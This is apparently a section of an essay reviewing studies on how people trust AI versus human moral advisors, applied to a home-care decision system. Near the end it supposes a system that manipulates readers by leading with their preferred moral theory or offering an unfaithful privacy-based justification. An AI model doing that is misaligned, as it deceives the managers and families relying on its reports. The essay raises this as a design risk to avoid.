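The first study had 1,008 participants. Half read advice from human experts and half read the same advice from AI systems. Each person faced two dilemmas and gave an answer before seeing any advice. In one dilemma, killing someone was the means of saving others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the people hiding in a cellar. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas away from six patients into a room with one soldier. One advisor recommended the sacrifice in one of the dilemmas, arguing that it would have better consequences overall. A different advisor rejected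 the sacrifice in the other dilemma, arguing that killing is wrong even when the results are good.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how trustworthy the advisor was, how willing they would be to trust it on other issues, and how much they would blame someone who followed its advice. AI advisors did worse than human advisors on all three. The test statistics imply a gap in trust of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, both here and in the second study. With a gap that size, someone who saw human advisors would give a higher trust rating than someone who saw AI advisors about 61% of the time. The paper's own standardised coefficients are smaller, at 0.12 and 0.29, probably because each describes only some of the conditions. Participants did not generally distrust the AI advisors, which still tended to score above the midpoint of the scale.

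Given the blame result, people may blame the home-care manager more if she follows an AI system's advice to tell the daughter than if she follows the same advice from a colleague.

### Direct harm and impartial helping

In the first study, people trusted the utilitarian advisor less when killing was the means of saving others, but more when the death was a side effect. They were also much more willing to accept the sacrifice in the side-effect cases, so they may have trusted whichever advisor agreed with them.

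The second study, with 1,030 people, kept the dilemmas about killing as a means and added two about impartial helping. In one, an engineer can spend a week building houses for people in need or stay with her mother, who is lonely and housebound after an operation. In the other, a father can give his savings to a malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. The utilitarian advisor favoured building the houses and giving to the malaria charity, and the other advisor appealed to special duties towards people close to us.

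| Dilemma | Own answers: utilitarian / non-utilitarian | More trusted advisor | More trusted after adjusting for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing as a side effect (first study) | 70% / 18% | Utilitarian | Non-utilitarian |
| Killing as a means (first study) | 42% / 46% | Non-utilitarian | Non-utilitarian |
| Killing as a means (second study) | 45% / 47% | Non-utilitarian | Non-utilitarian |
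| Impartial helping (second study) | 22% / 67% | Non-utilitarian | No clear difference |

The last column compares advisors after controlling for how much each participant agreed with the advice. Agreement was the strongest predictor of trust in every row, with coefficients between 0.48 and 0.63. With this control, the preference for non-utilitarian advisors shrank to about 0.1 in the dilemmas about killing and disappeared in the dilemmas about helping.

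People seem to distrust an advisor who puts strangers before family mainly because they disagree with the advice. But an advisor who recommends killing loses some trust even among people who would make the same choice, perhaps because they wonder what else the advisor would accept. In the second study, this extra loss of trust was larger for human advisors than for AI. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI advisor could therefore raise utilitarian options that a person would be reluctant to mention.

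An inconsistency in the table of adjusted results leaves some doubt about the contrast between killing and helping. For impartial helping, the table lists an F value of 74.49 for the kind of advice with a p-value of .861, but an F value that large would be highly significant. The coefficient of −0.03 fits the p-value, so the conclusion is probably right. Rerunning the analysis on the public data would settle the question.

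The preference for deontologists may also depend on the cases researchers choose. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, criticise earlier work for using a limited set of dilemmas and not testing whether details such as the risk of death change the result. The advisor's role can matter too. Myers and Everett cite an experiment with 23,000 people in 22 countries in which political leaders gained trust by supporting impartial helping, such as sending medicine where it would do the most good. Nobody has shown which pattern would hold for a home-care service. Telling the daughter breaks a confidence for the patient's own benefit, which is very different from smothering a baby to save other people.

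### What people expect from a machine

Participants in the second study also rated how much the advice surprised them. Non-utilitarian advice was more surprising from an AI, and utilitarian advice was more surprising from a human. In general, the more the advice surprised people, the less they trusted the advisor.

The last two studies, with 189 and 377 people, approached this from the other direction by describing advisors' answers and asking which advisor was an AI. In the larger one, an armed man tells James that he must kill a colleague at random or a bomb will kill five others. A second version replaces James with a woman called Julie, and a third raises the number of people at risk to about 1,000. Participants compared four advisors:

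| Advisor | James, 5 saved | Julie, 5 saved | James, 1,000 saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always utilitarian | Kill | Kill | Kill |
| Never utilitarian | Don't kill | Don't kill | Don't kill |
| Responds to the numbers | Don't kill | Don't kill | Kill |
| Responds to the name | Don't kill | Kill | Don't kill |

When asked which advisor was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% of respondents chose the one that was always utilitarian, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. Respondents most trusted the advisor that never recommended killing and least trusted the one that changed its answer for Julie.

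People also placed more trust in the advisor that never recommended killing than in the one that responded to the numbers. This is a problem for designers, because a good advisor should sometimes change its answer when the facts change. If new records showed that a nurse's visit leaves an 8% risk of collapse instead of 26%, the home-care system should switch from recommending that the service tell the daughter (A) to recommending that it send the nurse (C). Some managers might take that as a sign of unreliability. The participants saw only the pattern of answers, so a system that explained what had changed might avoid that reaction.

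In the first two studies, people who agreed with an AI's advice were also less inclined to expect to agree with it again than people who agreed with a human's advice. Myers and Everett conclude that people are more inclined to regard good advice as a fluke when it comes from an AI.

### When the wording or tone differs

Because the human and AI advisors in these studies gave identical advice, the gap in trust measures only the effect of the label. Comparing advice written by people with advice written by machines can give a different result. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column, and had GPT-4 answer them. The 187 participants, who included business students, scholars and clergy, rated the two sets of answers about equally useful, and 57% preferred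 the AI's in a direct choice. People may still be prejudiced against AI advisors, since well-written advice can make up for an unpopular label.

Tone alone seems to matter less than designers might expect. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants read either a life-or-death scenario or one with milder harm. A chatbot then gave either a utilitarian answer that accepted a trade-off or a deontological one that refused to cause harm, and the researchers also varied its conversational style. Participants rated the chatbot's competence, benevolence and integrity on seven-point scales, along with its capacity for moral emotions. Style alone had little effect on whether people saw the chatbot as a moral agent or as capable of moral emotions, and no single cue in the conversation guaranteed trust. A warm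 tone may not be enough, then, to make people trust a report about a man who might collapse.

### Influence without trust

Myers and Everett never asked participants to answer a dilemma again after receiving the advice, so their studies measure trust in the advisor but not its influence on their answers. Even the question about willingness to use the advisor asked how willing people would be to "trust" it on other issues.

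*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a summary in a psychology news journal, describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. People generally trusted human advisors more than AI, especially when the advice was utilitarian. Yet they tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, and moved further when it was deontological. The summary doesn't give effect sizes, name the countries or describe the dilemmas, so it supports the direction of these findings but not their importance.

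Smaller studies found similar results. In the laptop experiments, participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT but followed both equally. An earlier comparison of people in OECD countries and in India, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that the two groups differed over whether humans or AI were more capable, but neither had much preference between human and AI advice.

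One reason is that people rate how much they trust the advisor, but change their minds based on the advice itself. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others accepted the machine's recommendation but gave their own reasons for it, such as that fewer people would die, so they could find its suggestion sensible without accepting it as a moral authority.

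Trust and persuasion can also easily move in opposite directions because agreeing with the advice increases trust but leaves less room for persuasion. Suppose two managers rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they favour telling the daughter, and the system then advises them to tell her. The first manager starts at 95, so she already agrees with the advice. She gives the system 6 out of 7 for trust and stays at 95. The second starts at 20, gives it 3 out of 7, and moves to 35. She trusts the system less but changes her mind more, because her rating started further from the advice.

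The same arithmetic may partly explain why deontological advice had more influence. If most participants started near the utilitarian end of the scale, they had more room to move towards the deontological end. But some independent evidence suggests a real difference. In Wolff's fourth study, people who had first given a utilitarian answer to a sacrificial dilemma were especially likely to abandon it when the advice opposed it. Myers and Everett also cite a 2017 experiment by Bostyn and Roets in which people conformed to deontological majorities but not to consequentialist ones. People may find it easier to abandon a plan to kill someone than to adopt one, whoever gives the advice.

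A survey showing low trust is therefore poor evidence that the home-care service's managers are judging cases independently. The service would get better evidence by recording what each manager intends to do before she sees the recommendation, then counting how often she changes her mind.

### Agreeing with a decision and agreeing with its reasons

A manager might agree with the system's recommendation but reject its reasons, or the reverse. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) call agreement with the recommendation "decision alignment" and agreement with the reasons "reason alignment". They built three AI advisors to separate the two.

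The 121 participants, from the US and the UK, filled in a questionnaire of 21 short descriptions of people, rating how similar each person was to themselves. Their answers gave them scores for ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as benevolence (care for people close to you), achievement and security. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each setting two of these values against each other. The researchers assumed that each participant would favour the option that matched whichever of the two values they had scored higher on.

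In one dilemma, you can go to your friend Maya's 30th birthday party or stay at home to prepare for an important presentation. Someone who scores higher on benevolence than on achievement would see these replies:

| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the decision and the reasons | Go to the party | Maya needs you there |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | Handling both commitments builds your reputation |
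| Shares only the reasons | Stay at home | You'd be too worn out to be good company, and can give Maya proper attention later |

Participants were asked which advisor they would want to consult about a similar decision. They chose the advisor that shared their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. The 8-point gap between the first two has a 95% range of about 3 to 14 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative to their own choice, as long as it is based on values they hold.

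A simpler explanation is that participants picked an advisor who recommended what they already wanted to do. The researchers never asked them what they would do themselves, and two of the three advisors always recommended the option that the questionnaire predicted. Suppose that prediction was wrong 40% of the time. In those cases, only the third advisor would agree with the participant. In the other 60%, the first two would agree and would split the choices evenly. The result would be 40%, 30% and 30%, which is almost exactly what the study found.

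The choice of dilemmas makes this more plausible. Of the 121 participants, 107 put concern for others above personal success. In four of the dilemmas, the advisor that shared participants' reasons but not their values therefore usually recommended the more self-interested option, such as charging a fee to a friend who pays other performers but expects you to play the piano for free. Many kind people would charge that fee. The preference for this advisor was stronger in these four dilemmas than in the others.

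The near-tie between the two advisors that recommended the same option doesn't necessarily mean that reasons don't matter, because participants may have missed the difference in reasons that the researchers built in. A separate group that compared pairs of replies with the same recommendation rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5 on average.

### What a values questionnaire leaves out

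The questionnaire limits the findings in other ways too. It uses only which of two scores is higher, so someone who barely prefers benevolence to achievement gets the same advisors as someone who cares about little besides benevolence. It also measures general priorities, whereas a decision depends on circumstances, such as how often Maya has cancelled on you. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the same value can lead people to different actions.

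In the home-care case, two managers who both score high on benevolence could disagree because one wants to protect the patient's relationship with his daughter and the other wants to stop information being kept from her. Schwartz's values also differ from moral theories, so a high score for security or achievement doesn't show whether someone is a utilitarian or a deontologist.

### From asking advice to handing over the decision

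In the last part of the study, participants considered using the same three advisors for new tasks, without seeing what any of them would recommend. They could also choose none of them:

| Use of the advisor | Chose no advisor |
|---|---|
| Consult it | 12% |
| Let it draft a message to review | 27% |
| Let it act on the participant's behalf | 38% |

The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because both questions covered the same six tasks, including apologising to a friend and choosing which job applicants to move forward. The drafting question covered different situations. People with stronger value preferences were more likely to reject help with drafting: 41% of the top third did so, compared with 16% of the bottom third.

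In these tasks, the advisor that shared only people's reasons no longer had an advantage, and no other advisor clearly gained one. This may be because participants want different things from an agent than from an advisor, or because they were now choosing from memory instead of reading replies.

These choices were hypothetical, and participants answered for themselves. A patient might object more strongly than a manager to a system that acts without asking anyone. Even so, the results suggest the home-care service shouldn't treat managers' willingness to consult its system as permission to let it message families.

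### What this may mean for a report with several lenses

None of these studies tested a report with several lenses, so what follows is inference. Agreement was the best predictor of trust in Myers and Everett's studies, so readers of a four-lens report may judge it largely by the lens they already agree with. A manager who cares most about confidentiality may find the deontological paragraph sound and conclude that the whole analysis is good, including a recommendation to tell the daughter.

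A system could exploit this by leading with whichever moral theory each reader prefers. It could even use the manager's concern for confidentiality to argue for telling the daughter: "If he collapses, neighbours and an ambulance crew may learn about his health. Telling one person he trusts could protect his privacy." This argument isn't absurd, but it played no part in the calculation, where deontology gave telling the daughter a score of 0. The explanation would therefore be unfaithful, however well it matched her values.

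Changing only the order of the paragraphs is harder to object to, since every sentence could still be true. Researchers could test its effect by asking people which theory they find most convincing, then randomly putting that theory first or last in otherwise identical reports. Until someone does this, using the same order for every reader is safer. The service could start with the theory that made the most difference between the two leading options, which in the patient's case is utilitarianism. A reader who dislikes utilitarianism may trust the report less, but she will learn why the system chose as it did.

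Myers and Everett warn that developers could favour non-utilitarian advice to gain trust, even where it isn't justified. A designer might even drop the utilitarian lens altogether. If the service did this in the patient's case and rescaled the other three credences to add up to 1, sending the nurse would score 6.14, doing nothing 5.86 and telling the daughter 2.86. Telling the daughter, which had narrowly come first, would now come last by a wide margin.
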